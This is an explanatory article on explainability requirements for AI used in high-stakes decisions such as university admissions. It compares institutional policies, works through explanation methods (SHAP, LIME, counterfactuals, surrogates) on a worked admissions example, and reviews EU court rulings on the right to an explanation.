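# Explainability requirements for high-stakes AI decisions: what people must be able to understand, and when black-box systems should be discouraged

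## What is being asked when an AI decision must be understandable?

Under explainability requirements, an organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make or support decisions about people must be able to give an understandable account of those decisions. Legislators write these requirements into data protection and AI law, regulators and standards bodies issue guidance on them, and universities, employers and lenders adopt their own versions. They often come with advice to avoid opaque systems, or at least be wary of them, when a decision matters a great deal to the person concerned. Admission and grading are standard examples, and this section compares university policies. These policies usually state the requirement briefly. How much work it creates depends on what "understandable" means, and people use the word to mean different things.

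### One refusal, two sets of questions

Suppose that a university receives more applications for a master's programme than its staff can read closely, and that the admissions office uses a scoring tool. One applicant gets a letter of refusal. The office had recorded three things about her, each on a scale from 0 to 100: 72 for exam marks, 60 for her personal statement (a human reader gave that mark) and 80 for the disadvantages she had faced at school. The tool multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

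0.6 × 72 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 = 69.2

The office makes offers to applicants with 70 or more.

The formula is called a model, a rule that turns information about a case into an output. The three recorded items are its features, 69.2 is her score, and 70 is the threshold. The model produces the score, but people at the university chose the threshold, so an account of the model alone does not explain the refusal. The university is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, whether or not it also built it. The applicant is the affected person, and the decision is a high-stakes decision, meaning one that strongly affects a person's opportunities or rights. *AI and high-risk uses*, a guide to the European Union's AI Act from the University of the Basque Country (EHU), lists sensitive uses in education that fit this definition well: admission, assessment with academic or administrative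 effects, placement in levels or pathways, and the monitoring of exams.

The applicant will want to know whether a machine had a part in the refusal, what information it used, what counted against her, whether the office had her details right, and what she can do now. The university's own committee has other concerns, and the University of California (UC) Academic Senate's *Report of the Academic Senate Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives a fair sample of them. UC faculty exercise their authority over admissions through the Senate, and the workgroup recommended that faculty committees approve new admissions tools before the office adopts them, that the tools be secure, auditable and free of bias, and that the whole process be replicable and documented in case of legal review.

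Requiring only that admissions decisions be "understandable" does not settle whether the university owes an explanation to the applicant or information to the committee. The admissions office could satisfy every item on the committee's list and still send a two-line letter of refusal. It could also write the applicant an excellent letter, but the committee would not learn from it whether the tool treats applicants from different schools alike.

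### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Policies tend to use transparency, interpretability and explainability interchangeably, though they mean different things. Transparency concerns what the deployer tells people about the system. A model is interpretable if a person who has it in front of them can follow how it gets from features to output. An output is explainable if someone can give an account of it that the recipient can follow. That account may come from a separate method that analysts apply to a model nobody can follow directly.

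Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Explainable AI in education*, a report for an online community of educators set up by the European Commission. They describe interpretability as passive, a property a model has to some degree, and explainability as active, because it requires a further step to clarify what the model did. They add a fourth term, understandability, for how much sense an explanation makes to its audience given what they already know.

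A system can have one of these properties without the others. The applicant's three-weight formula is an interpretable model because its form is simple enough for people to follow how it reaches each output. If the university keeps the formula secret, it is still interpretable, but the university is not being transparent. If the office replaces it with a decision forest, the software combines the results of perhaps several hundred branching diagrams of yes-or-no questions. The university could be fully transparent by publishing every branch, but no reader would be able to trace a refusal through all of them. Even if the forest is neither public nor interpretable, the vendor could supply a sentence of explanation with each score, which might or might not accurately describe how the forest produced it.

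A black-box model is a model that people cannot follow from input to output, either because it is too complex or because someone keeps its workings secret.

Institutions define these terms differently, and the difference affects what a promise of explainability requires. A presidential working group of the University of California (2021) defined explainability in its glossary as how easy it is to understand the internal logic by which a model makes a prediction. It placed linear models and small decision trees towards the explainable end, and neural networks and decision forests towards the other. Bellas and colleagues, like most technical writers, would call this property interpretability. Suppose a campus has promised that its methods will be explainable. Under the glossary's definition, it would have to justify buying a neural network where a small decision tree would have served. Under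 the definition those writers use, it could buy the network together with software that generates reasons, and consider the promise kept.

### Where the opacity comes from

The reason a person cannot understand a decision matters because different causes call for different remedies. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), which examines systems that classify and rank people and things, such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms used at scale.

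Even a simple model can be a black box if the institution using it keeps it secret. When the University of California working group interviewed admissions staff, it learned that several campuses had long used statistical models, typically a weighted average with manual adjustments. The features included school grades, socioeconomic factors, and a personal statement that a human usually read and scored. The university published its admissions criteria but not the formulas, and it gave refused applicants no individual explanation. People can understand a weighted average, so only the university's secrecy kept applicants from understanding how the models assessed them. The working group saw a reason for this secrecy, which was that a sophisticated consultant who knew the formula might tailor an application to it. But it also observed that applicants already tailor their applications to what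 they think human readers prefer, which weakens the objection.

Disclosure does less for someone who lacks the technical knowledge to use it. A table of weights would be enough for a statistician but of little use to an applicant who doesn't know what a weighted average is. Bellas and colleagues sort the audiences for explanations by expertise, and their lowest tier, "AI novices", includes regulatory bodies and administrative staff as well as students, teachers and loan applicants. The people who are supposed to check a system may therefore need plain language as much as the people it scores. The remedies for this lack of knowledge are training, better writing, or an expert who acts on someone's behalf.

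Complexity is harder to deal with. The same report gives the example of an AI assistant that diagnoses a fault in a car from a clicking noise when the car turns. One version uses rules, including one that clicking plus turning indicates a joint problem, and that rule also serves as the explanation. The other version is a neural network. It converts the type of sound, the action of the car and the car's age into numbers, passes them through a layer of intermediate nodes with weights such as 0.8 and −0.3, and returns an 85% probability that the joint is at fault. All of these numbers can be inspected, but none is a reason a mechanic would recognise. Networks in actual use can have millions of weights or more. Publishing the weights or teaching people statistics does not help, because even experts cannot follow them. The remaining options are to choose a simpler model or to rely on a post-hoc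 explanation, which a separate method produces after the developer has built the model.

A policy against "black boxes" may therefore address only one source of opacity. A ban on complex models, for example, would not have covered the Californian formulas, and requiring publication would not make a neural network understandable.

### The wording of university policies

*AI Ethical Guidelines*, published in June 2025 by EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, is the best-known guidance in the United States and has this limitation. Its principle of "Transparency and Explainability" promises clear, understandable information about how AI systems operate. The item headed "Avoidance of Black Boxes" appears separately, under accountability, and is narrower than its title. It says institutions should "remain cautious with cloud-based solutions that are opaque". The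 stated concern is that a university must answer for a supplier's product it cannot inspect or change. The wording does not cover an equally opaque model on the campus's own servers. "Cautious" is also much weaker than "avoidance", and EDUCAUSE sets no test of how opaque is too opaque.

The guidelines include an admissions scenario in which a college uses "probability of success" scores for a year and then discovers that they favour applicants with certain backgrounds, for reasons nobody understands. The discussion questions are all for the committee and concern the training data, the weights, human oversight and continuing review. They do not address what the college should tell the applicants it had already refused.

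Under the transparency principle on the University of California's *AI Governance and Transparency* page, whose wording is unchanged since the working group proposed it in 2021, people should know when the university is using AI tools. Campuses should use methods that are "explainable, to the extent possible", and the people affected should be able to understand the outcomes, how to contest them and the remedies for any harm. "To the extent possible" could mean as far as the model a campus has already bought allows, in which case the most opaque product would bring the lightest duty. It could also mean as far as the models the campus might have chosen would allow, which would limit what it could buy. The phrase applies only to the methods, so read literally, the principle requires the university to give people an understandable outcome even where it cannot explain the method. It does not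 specify what would count as understanding an outcome without understanding the method.

University College Dublin (UCD) makes the strongest written commitments. Its principles commit it to making AI-driven grading and admissions processes "explainable and auditable", which covers both the student and the auditor. They also commit UCD, more directly than the American texts do, to not using AI at all where the risks to fairness, equity or accountability are unacceptably high, and give student admissions and progression as examples. This commitment applies only once somebody has judged the risk too high, so it does not ban AI in admissions outright. UCD does not say who makes that judgment, by what measure, or whether opacity by itself counts as such a risk.

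Explanation can also be lost when a principle is turned into practical requirements. In the University of Oklahoma's *OU AI Working Group Principles for AI*, the transparency principle includes the aspiration that systems be open in their design, function and process. Its operational requirements are to document the system's name, version, role and data inputs, and to disclose the use of AI to "appropriate users" where it affects high-impact outcomes. Staff could fully meet these requirements without explaining the system or its decisions to anyone.

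There is some evidence that this pattern is general. In *The Due Process Deficit*, Teleki, Choi and colleagues (2026) had three paid annotators per institution search the public documents of 79 US universities for eleven features of AI governance. The universities did best on stating rules and supporting faculty, and worse on feedback channels and safeguards around software that detects AI-written work. The evidence is indirect because the eleven items concern coursework, policy-making and misconduct rather than admissions, and because the annotators could record only what they found in at most five minutes per item. Still, a student who wants to dispute a decision needs a procedure as well as a principle, and the annotators had trouble finding procedures.

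### "Understandable in general terms" as a middle standard

A requirement that AI decisions be understandable in general terms has no settled technical meaning. The most sensible reading is that it requires more than bare notice but less than full technical disclosure.

The UW Graduate School's *AI in Admissions Guidance* (2026) requires graduate programmes at the University of Washington to give applicants notice of which AI tools they use in admissions and for what purpose. With notice alone, the refused applicant would learn little more than that a tool had scored her application. At the other extreme, the university hands over the code and the weights, which is complete but of no use to most applicants and, where the model is complex, of limited use to anybody. An account in general terms would fall in between. For the three-weight formula, the university might tell applicants that the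 tool ranks them by exam marks, a reader's score for the personal statement and a measure of disadvantage, that exam marks count most, that staff make offers above a fixed score, and how to ask for a review.

A policy that adopts the standard still has to decide to whom the university owes the account, what the account is about, how detailed it should be and what it is for.

The choice of audience is easy to get wrong because technical documents focus on users. The technical specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) is organised around the objectives of "stakeholders", and its summary gives a non-exhaustive list of examples: academia, industry, policy makers and end users. But the end user of an admissions scoring tool is the admissions officer. The applicant never uses it, so a university can meet the needs of all its "users" without telling her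 anything. A policy meant to benefit her should name the affected person and, separately, the oversight body, meaning whoever is responsible for checking the system.

In *What goes into an explanation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, lists six possible subjects for an explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on people. The ICO also distinguishes explanations of the process (how the organisation designed and ran the system) from explanations of a particular outcome. A related distinction, between global explanations of a model's behaviour across all cases and local explanations of a single output, needs its own section. Most policy wording omits the difference between an explanation and a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is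 right or permitted. The formula explains how the applicant got 69.2 but doesn't show that exam marks deserve six-tenths of the weight, which she may well think is what she was asking about.

Institutions mostly do not specify how detailed an explanation must be. A draft University of Colorado policy lets expectations of disclosure and explanation vary with context, impact and the type of AI. The UC Academic Senate workgroup held that transparency must suit the data and the use, and suggested that a notice on an admissions website might be enough for the routine collection of applicants' data. This flexibility is reasonable, but it gives a refused applicant no standard to hold the university to. A more definite approach is to explain decisions in layers. Bellas and colleagues recommend starting with a basic statement, for instance that a tutoring system used a student's quiz results to find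 weak areas, and offering a fuller one on how the system combined the quizzes and weighted each question by difficulty. Oversight bodies need more detail still. The University of California working group wanted documentation of how developers collected the data, which population they sampled, which features they selected and how they trained the model, including the loss function, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

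The purpose of an explanation should be settled before the other questions, because it largely determines their answers. One purpose is contestation, which means challenging a decision and having it reconsidered. In its discussion of automated grading, the same working group reasoned that if students and instructors cannot understand how the university reached a grade, they cannot challenge it effectively, and the university's own appeals process suffers. Contestation requires more specific information than reassurance does. Suppose the reader gave the refused applicant's personal statement 63, but a clerk entered 60. With the correct figure, her score would be 70.1 and she would have a place. A general description of the tool, however clear, would not reveal the mistake. She would need to see the numbers that the office had recorded about her.

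## How do global and local explanations differ?

A global explanation, such as a general description of the scoring tool, covers how a model behaves across all cases. A local explanation gives the reasons for the model's output in one case. A breakdown of the refused applicant's score, for example, would have shown her the clerk's typing error.

The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* gives priority to local explanations because the main concern is to make results clear to the people they affect. It also describes global explanations as just as important. These positions are compatible because an organisation often cannot construct an accurate local explanation without knowing how features and outputs relate across the whole model, and it cannot check a system for fairness one case at a time.

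### Ana's refusal

A hypothetical admissions model uses three features: an exam mark out of 100, an essay score that a reader gives in whole marks from 0 to 6, and prior college credit, recorded as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not.

score = 0.05 × exam mark + 0.4 × essay score + 0.6 × prior credit

The office admits everyone who scores 6.0 or more. Ana has an exam mark of 78, an essay score of 4 and no prior credit. Her score is 3.9 + 1.6 + 0 = 5.5, so the office refuses her.

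The formula and the threshold together are a complete global explanation, since anyone who has them can work out the result for any applicant. The weights are still easy to misread. The exam has the smallest weight, 0.05, but that is per mark, so a full 100 marks would add 5 points to a score, while the essay can add at most 2.4 and prior credit 0.6. However, if nearly all applicants have exam marks between 70 and 90, the exam separates those applicants by at most one point. Whether "exam marks count most" is a fair general description therefore depends partly on who applies.

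### Global explanations of a black box

Analysts can still feed applicants into a black-box model and read off the scores, which is all that several post-hoc methods need. Ana's formula is known, so running these methods on it as if it were a black box makes their results easy to check.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio:

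importance = error after scrambling the feature ÷ original error

To calculate this ratio, an analyst needs past cases with a known right answer, such as the scores that a panel of experienced readers gave the same applicants. She measures the model's average error on these cases, then shuffles the exam marks so that each applicant keeps their own essay score and credit but gets somebody else's exam mark. Without retraining the model, she measures the error again and divides it by the original error. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubled, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on exam marks at all.

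Fisher and colleagues show that, for additive models such as this one, the ratio can be calculated from the weights. Suppose the average squared error is 0.5, exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 and essay scores of 1, and half the applicants have prior credit. If the features are unrelated to one another and the model's errors are random, shuffling a feature adds 2 × weight² × variance to the error. For exam marks that is 2 × 0.05² × 10² = 0.5, which doubles the error and gives a ratio of 2.0. The ratio is 1.64 for the essay and 1.36 for prior credit.

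These numbers rank the features but do not show whether a high exam mark helps or hurts. They also describe only one model. Another model could predict equally well while relying on different features, so Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the range of reliance across all models of a given type that predict nearly as well. They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending and whose maker keeps its workings secret. Using models that reproduced its scores fairly accurately, they found that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

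Partial dependence shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect. Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning covers it in the chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*. For a chosen value v of one feature, the calculation is

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, the other features of applicant i)

where f is the model and the sum runs over all n applicants. The analyst sets everybody's exam mark to 60, leaves their essays and credit alone, and averages the resulting scores. Then she repeats this with 70, 80 and so on. If applicants average 4.5 on the essay and half have credit, the averages are 5.1, 5.6, 6.1 and 6.6 for marks of 60, 70, 80 and 90, a straight line that rises by 0.05 per mark. With a black box the line may bend. In Molnar's example, a model of bicycle hire, the predicted number of rentals rises with temperature up to about 20 degrees, then levels off and drops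 slightly around 30.

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the black box. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* explains how to build one, using car insurance pricing as its example. Developers train the black box, run it on a new dataset, and then train an interpretable model with the black box's predictions as the target. The surrogate therefore learns to copy those predictions even when they are wrong.

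For the admissions model, the surrogate might be a small decision tree that predicts a place for applicants with prior credit if their exam mark is at least 72, and for those without it if their mark is at least 84. The tree correctly predicts that Ana is refused, but it gets some other applicants wrong because it ignores the essay. For example, an applicant with an exam mark of 80, an essay score of 6 and no prior credit scores 6.4 in the model and gets a place, but the tree predicts a refusal.

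Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the original model. If the tree and the model agree on 820 of 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 82%, and the tree gives a different result from the model for the other 180. For numerical scores, the ICO's *Annexe 3* suggests R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared differences between the surrogate's and the model's scores to the variation in the model's own scores. A tree with more questions would have higher fidelity but be harder for people to follow. High fidelity shows only that the outputs match, and the surrogate may reach them differently. A later section discusses how far such explanations can be trusted.

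### Ana's score compared with the average

A feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between Ana's score and the average score. If the average exam mark is 80, the average essay score is 4.5 and half the applicants get credit, the average score is 4.0 + 1.8 + 0.3 = 6.1. Ana's score is 0.6 lower, so SHAP divides −0.6 among the features.

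The share of feature i, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! × (p − s − 1)! ÷ p! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here p is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, including the empty group. The number of features in S is s. The value v(S) is the average score when the features in S have Ana's values and the others vary as they do among applicants. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when somebody who knows the features in S also learns feature i. The first bracket is the group's weight, which is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are put in random order. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one, and 1/3 for the group of two.

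Somebody who knows nothing about Ana would expect a score of 6.1. On learning that she has no prior credit, they would expect 5.8. The drop is 0.3 no matter what else they know, because this model simply adds its parts together, so the weighted average is 0.3 too. For any linear model with unrelated features, each attribution is the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average:

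- exam mark: 0.05 × (78 − 80) = −0.1
- essay score: 0.4 × (4 − 4.5) = −0.2
- prior credit: 0.6 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.3

Added to the average of 6.1, the features' shares give exactly 5.5. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values have this property and also meet two other requirements: a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

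Overall, the model relies most on exam marks and least on prior credit, but for Ana the order is reversed. Both rankings are correct. Exam marks vary a great deal among applicants, so scrambling them makes the model's predictions much worse, but Ana's mark is close to the average, so it matters less for her.

Analysts rarely calculate Shapley values exactly. The number of possible groups of features doubles with every added feature, and a model with 30 features has more than a billion groups, so the software estimates the values from a sample of them.

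The choice of comparison group matters more to anyone writing a refusal letter. Suppose the office compares Ana only with applicants who also lack prior credit, and whose exam marks and essays are otherwise like everybody else's. Their average score is 5.8. Her attribution for credit is now 0, while those for the exam and essay remain −0.1 and −0.2. The main reason for her low score has changed from credit to the essay, though the model and her record are the same. Molnar gives a real example in *Shapley Values*, another chapter of his textbook. When he compared one penguin with its own species instead of with all penguins, body weight became the main reason for a model's prediction of its sex. An office that reports attributions should therefore say whom it is comparing the applicant with.

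### The model's behaviour close to Ana

LIME is the other well-known attribution method. It fits a simple model g to the black box f in the neighbourhood of one case x. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L is the error of the imitation near x and Ω is a penalty for complexity, for instance a cap on the number of features that g may use. In their main version the error is

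L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The software makes many altered copies of the case and scores each one with the black box. For a text, it makes the copies by removing words at random, and it records which words remain. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, then fits a linear model to the weighted results.

For Ana, the copies would be imaginary applicants with slightly different marks. Because the admissions model is linear, a version of LIME that varied the raw marks and kept all three features would return the same slopes, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6, for every applicant. If the model were curved, the slopes would hold only for applicants like her. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all near one case, and vice versa.

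A local explanation can still expose a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell texts about Christianity from texts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of texts not used in training. When they used LIME to explain one classification, the influential words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. One explanation was enough to raise suspicion, but a count across the data was needed to show the extent of the problem. For this reason, they also propose showing people a selection of explained cases that together represent the model's behaviour.

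### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Ana was 0.5 points short of the 6.0 she needed. She would have reached 6.0 with an exam mark of 88, 6.1 with prior credit, or 6.3 with an essay score of 6. An essay score of 5 would have left her at 5.9.

To find such statements for a black box, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for an altered case x′ that minimises

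λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the gap between the altered case's score and the target y′, here 6.0. The second is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The software keeps raising λ, which makes missing the target more and more costly, until the score is close enough. (For a threshold, an office would accept anything at or above the target.) For the distance, they propose

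d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

Each feature's change is divided by its median absolute deviation, the typical distance of applicants from the median. This puts marks out of 100 and scores out of 6 on a common scale. If the deviations are 7 for the exam, 1 for the essay and 0.5 for prior credit, Ana's options compare as follows:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exam mark 80 and essay score 5 | 6.0 | 1.29 |
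| Exam mark 88 | 6.0 | 1.43 |
| Essay score 6 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Prior credit | 6.1 | 2 |

The nearest option combines two small improvements, but it may not be the most useful, because Ana might be able to retake the exam but not the essay. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account what they can change.

The choice of distance can produce odd results. These researchers tested the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a plain, unscaled distance, the software returned −0.3 for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, it returned an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student, whose actual average was 2.7. Scaling the distance removed the absurd grades.

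### Why an attribution is not advice

Ten more exam marks would have got Ana in, but if she reads that prior credit contributed −0.3 and the exam only −0.1, she will probably conclude that the exam is not worth retaking. Another applicant, Ben, has an exam mark of 80, an essay score of 4 and no credit. His exam attribution is zero because his mark is average, but a mark of 88 would raise his score from 5.6 to 6.0 and get him a place.

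Attributions measure the distance from the average, while counterfactuals measure the distance from the threshold. If the office raised the threshold to 7.0, Ana's attributions would all stay the same. Her counterfactuals would all fail, because she would need an exam mark of 108, and neither a perfect essay nor prior credit would be enough alone. If the applicants were stronger next year, her attributions would change but her counterfactuals would not.

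In *Shapley Values*, Molnar warns against reading a Shapley value as the effect of changing a feature. It cannot support a statement such as "if I earned €300 more a year, my credit score would rise by 5 points". Counterfactuals are also limited because they hold everything else fixed, whereas a year spent earning college credit might well change Ana's exam mark too. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because accurate models of how such things affect each other are difficult to build, and because treating features as independent suits one intended use, checking a record for errors.

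### When features work in combination

So far, prior credit has been worth the same to everyone. Suppose the office changes the rule so that prior credit adds 1.2 points for applicants with an essay score of 5 or 6 and nothing for the rest. The effect of one feature now depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Half the applicants score at least 5 on the essay, and prior credit is equally common in both halves.

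The university could truthfully announce that prior credit raises an applicant's score by 0.6 on average. A partial dependence plot would show the average score rising from 5.8 without credit to 6.4 with it, as under the old rule. If Ana believes the announcement, earns the credit and applies again with an otherwise identical record, she will score 5.5 again. No applicant actually gains 0.6, because credit adds either 1.2 or nothing to each score.

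The attributions change as well. Learning that Ana lacks prior credit lowers someone's expectation by 0.3 if they don't yet know her essay score, but makes no difference if they do. Averaged over the possible orders, prior credit gets −0.15, the essay −0.35 and the exam −0.1, which again add up to −0.6. So the attributions partly explain Ana's below-average score by her missing credit, although having it would not have changed her score. A counterfactual search would correctly stop suggesting prior credit alone as a way for her to get in.

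Herbinger calls the distortion in global summaries aggregation bias. One way to reduce it is an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws one line per person instead of a single average (scikit-learn, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*). For prior credit, half the lines would be flat and half would rise by 1.2. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) study another method, surrogate trees, which divide applicants into regions and explain each region with a simple additive model. A tree with one split, at an essay score of 5, would describe the new rule perfectly.

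The opposite error, in which a correct local explanation hides a pattern across a group, is harder for an applicant to notice. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants come from schools that offer no college-level courses. None of them has prior credit, while 500 of the other 600 applicants do. Exam marks and essays are similar in both groups. Ana went to one of the schools without college-level courses. The office correctly tells her that, with her essay score, prior credit would have made no difference. A committee that reviewed only her file could reasonably conclude that her school had not disadvantaged her.

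Across all applicants, however, those from schools without the courses average 5.8, while those from other schools average 6.3. The whole difference comes from applicants with strong essays, among whom it averages one point. The school would not appear in any attribution, because it is not a feature of the model. Even a complete collection of refusal letters would not reveal the gap unless somebody grouped them by school and compared them with the admissions.

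Wachter and colleagues found something similar in the law-school data. In their example, the counterfactuals for the two black students with below-average predicted grades included being white, but those for the white students never changed race. A white student's own explanation would therefore have given her no reason to think that the model used race. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes a protected characteristic is evidence that the decision depended on it, but a counterfactual that leaves the characteristic unchanged is not evidence that it was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

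A letter to one person can include some of this wider information. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* recommends explaining fairness by telling people how others similar to them were treated, for example whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would have had the same result. For Ana, the useful comparison would be with applicants from other kinds of school, and the office can make it only if it records where applicants studied.

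### Matching explanations to questions

The ICO advises organisations to combine methods, so that people can see how the model works, what part each feature plays and what would change a decision. The table below matches these methods to questions. Every row uses the original formula except the one on schools. Two of the questions need something other than an explanation of the model. The table leaves out whether prior credit should be worth 0.6 points, because that is a question of justification.

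| Question | What can answer it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| How does the tool score people, and what score is enough? | Weights and threshold, if the model is interpretable | 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6; 6.0 |
| Which features does its accuracy depend on? | Permutation importance | Exam 2.0, essay 1.64, credit 1.36 |
| How does the average score change with one feature? | Partial dependence | Up 0.05 per exam mark |
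| What simple rule comes close to the model? | Surrogate, with its fidelity | Exam mark of 72 with credit, 84 without; 82% agreement |
| Why did Ana score below the average applicant? | Shapley values, with the comparison group | Exam −0.1, essay −0.2, credit −0.3 |
| How would small changes affect Ana's score? | LIME | Slopes of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6 |
| What would have got Ana a place? | Counterfactuals | Exam mark of 88, essay score of 6, or prior credit |
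| Did the office have Ana's details right? | The recorded features themselves | 78, 4, no credit |
| Do applicants from some schools do worse? | Comparison of scores and decisions across groups | Average of 5.8 against 6.3, under the changed rule |

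## What must the affected person be told?

The methods described above could answer most of Ana's questions. Whether the university is legally required to answer them depends on where it operates, how much its staff took part in the decision and, in California, whether it is a for-profit business. The European Union (EU) has the most developed law, because its highest court has ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain.

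### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also requires the organisation to give a person who asks "meaningful information about the logic involved".

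Neither article mentions an explanation. Only recital 71 does, listing "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals are part of a law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals are not legally binding on their own.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not, because legislators had kept that right out of the binding text. They also pointed out that the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what organisations must tell people when they obtain their data. There is usually no decision to explain at that point, so they argued that the phrase could only mean a general account of how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia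 Powles answered that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest a decision. The dispute was largely about whether a global explanation of the system was enough or the person could demand a local explanation of the decision about them.

### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide whose decision needed explaining. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because lenders were free to use its scores as they liked.

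The judges disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract, the National Law Review reports. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusals of credit fall under Article 22. To determine whether a score is a decision, the judges relied on the German court's description of how closely lenders followed the scores. They also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the lender had taken a decision. SCHUFA would then have owed no explanation, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

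The same reasoning would apply to a company that sells scores to admissions offices, if the offices nearly always follow them. Ana's case is simpler, since her university admits everyone who scores 6.0 or more and refuses everyone else. A human reader marked her essay, but that mark was only an input. The effect on her is also serious enough, because European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions give university admission as an example.

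But if admissions officers read each file and often depart from the score, the decision is not solely automated, and the university can argue that it does not have to explain the logic to her. The judges gave no figure for how often staff must depart from a score before a decision counts as the staff's own.

### A ten-euro phone contract

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secret protection.

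In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found against the company. The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the score came about. The ruling became final, yet the company disclosed nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had already done its duty.

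CK then turned to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert concluded that it had to disclose at least the personal data that went into each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court also noticed that the information the company had sent CK showed her to have very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. It asked the CJEU how much she was entitled to know.

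The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The judges began with the wording, which varies between languages. The Dutch text requires useful information, the Romanian requires relevant information, and the English "meaningful" can mean intelligible or valuable. They treated these meanings as complementary. They then reasoned from the purpose of the right, as Selbst and Powles had. People who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it, so the information must be good enough to let them contest it.

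A person can therefore require the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used her data to obtain a specific result. The account CK had received did not match the assessment behind her refusal, so the judges required the company to explain how it had reached the real result. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, and must show the person which of her data the organisation used. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it must show how the data were used.

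A complex mathematical formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This rules out sending CK the expert's list and leaving her to make sense of it. But an organisation must still explain its decision, however complex the system. The explanation must therefore be short and true, which is easy for a points table and may be very hard for a neural network. The judges did not prohibit models that cannot be explained in this way, but a university that buys one takes on the legal risk.

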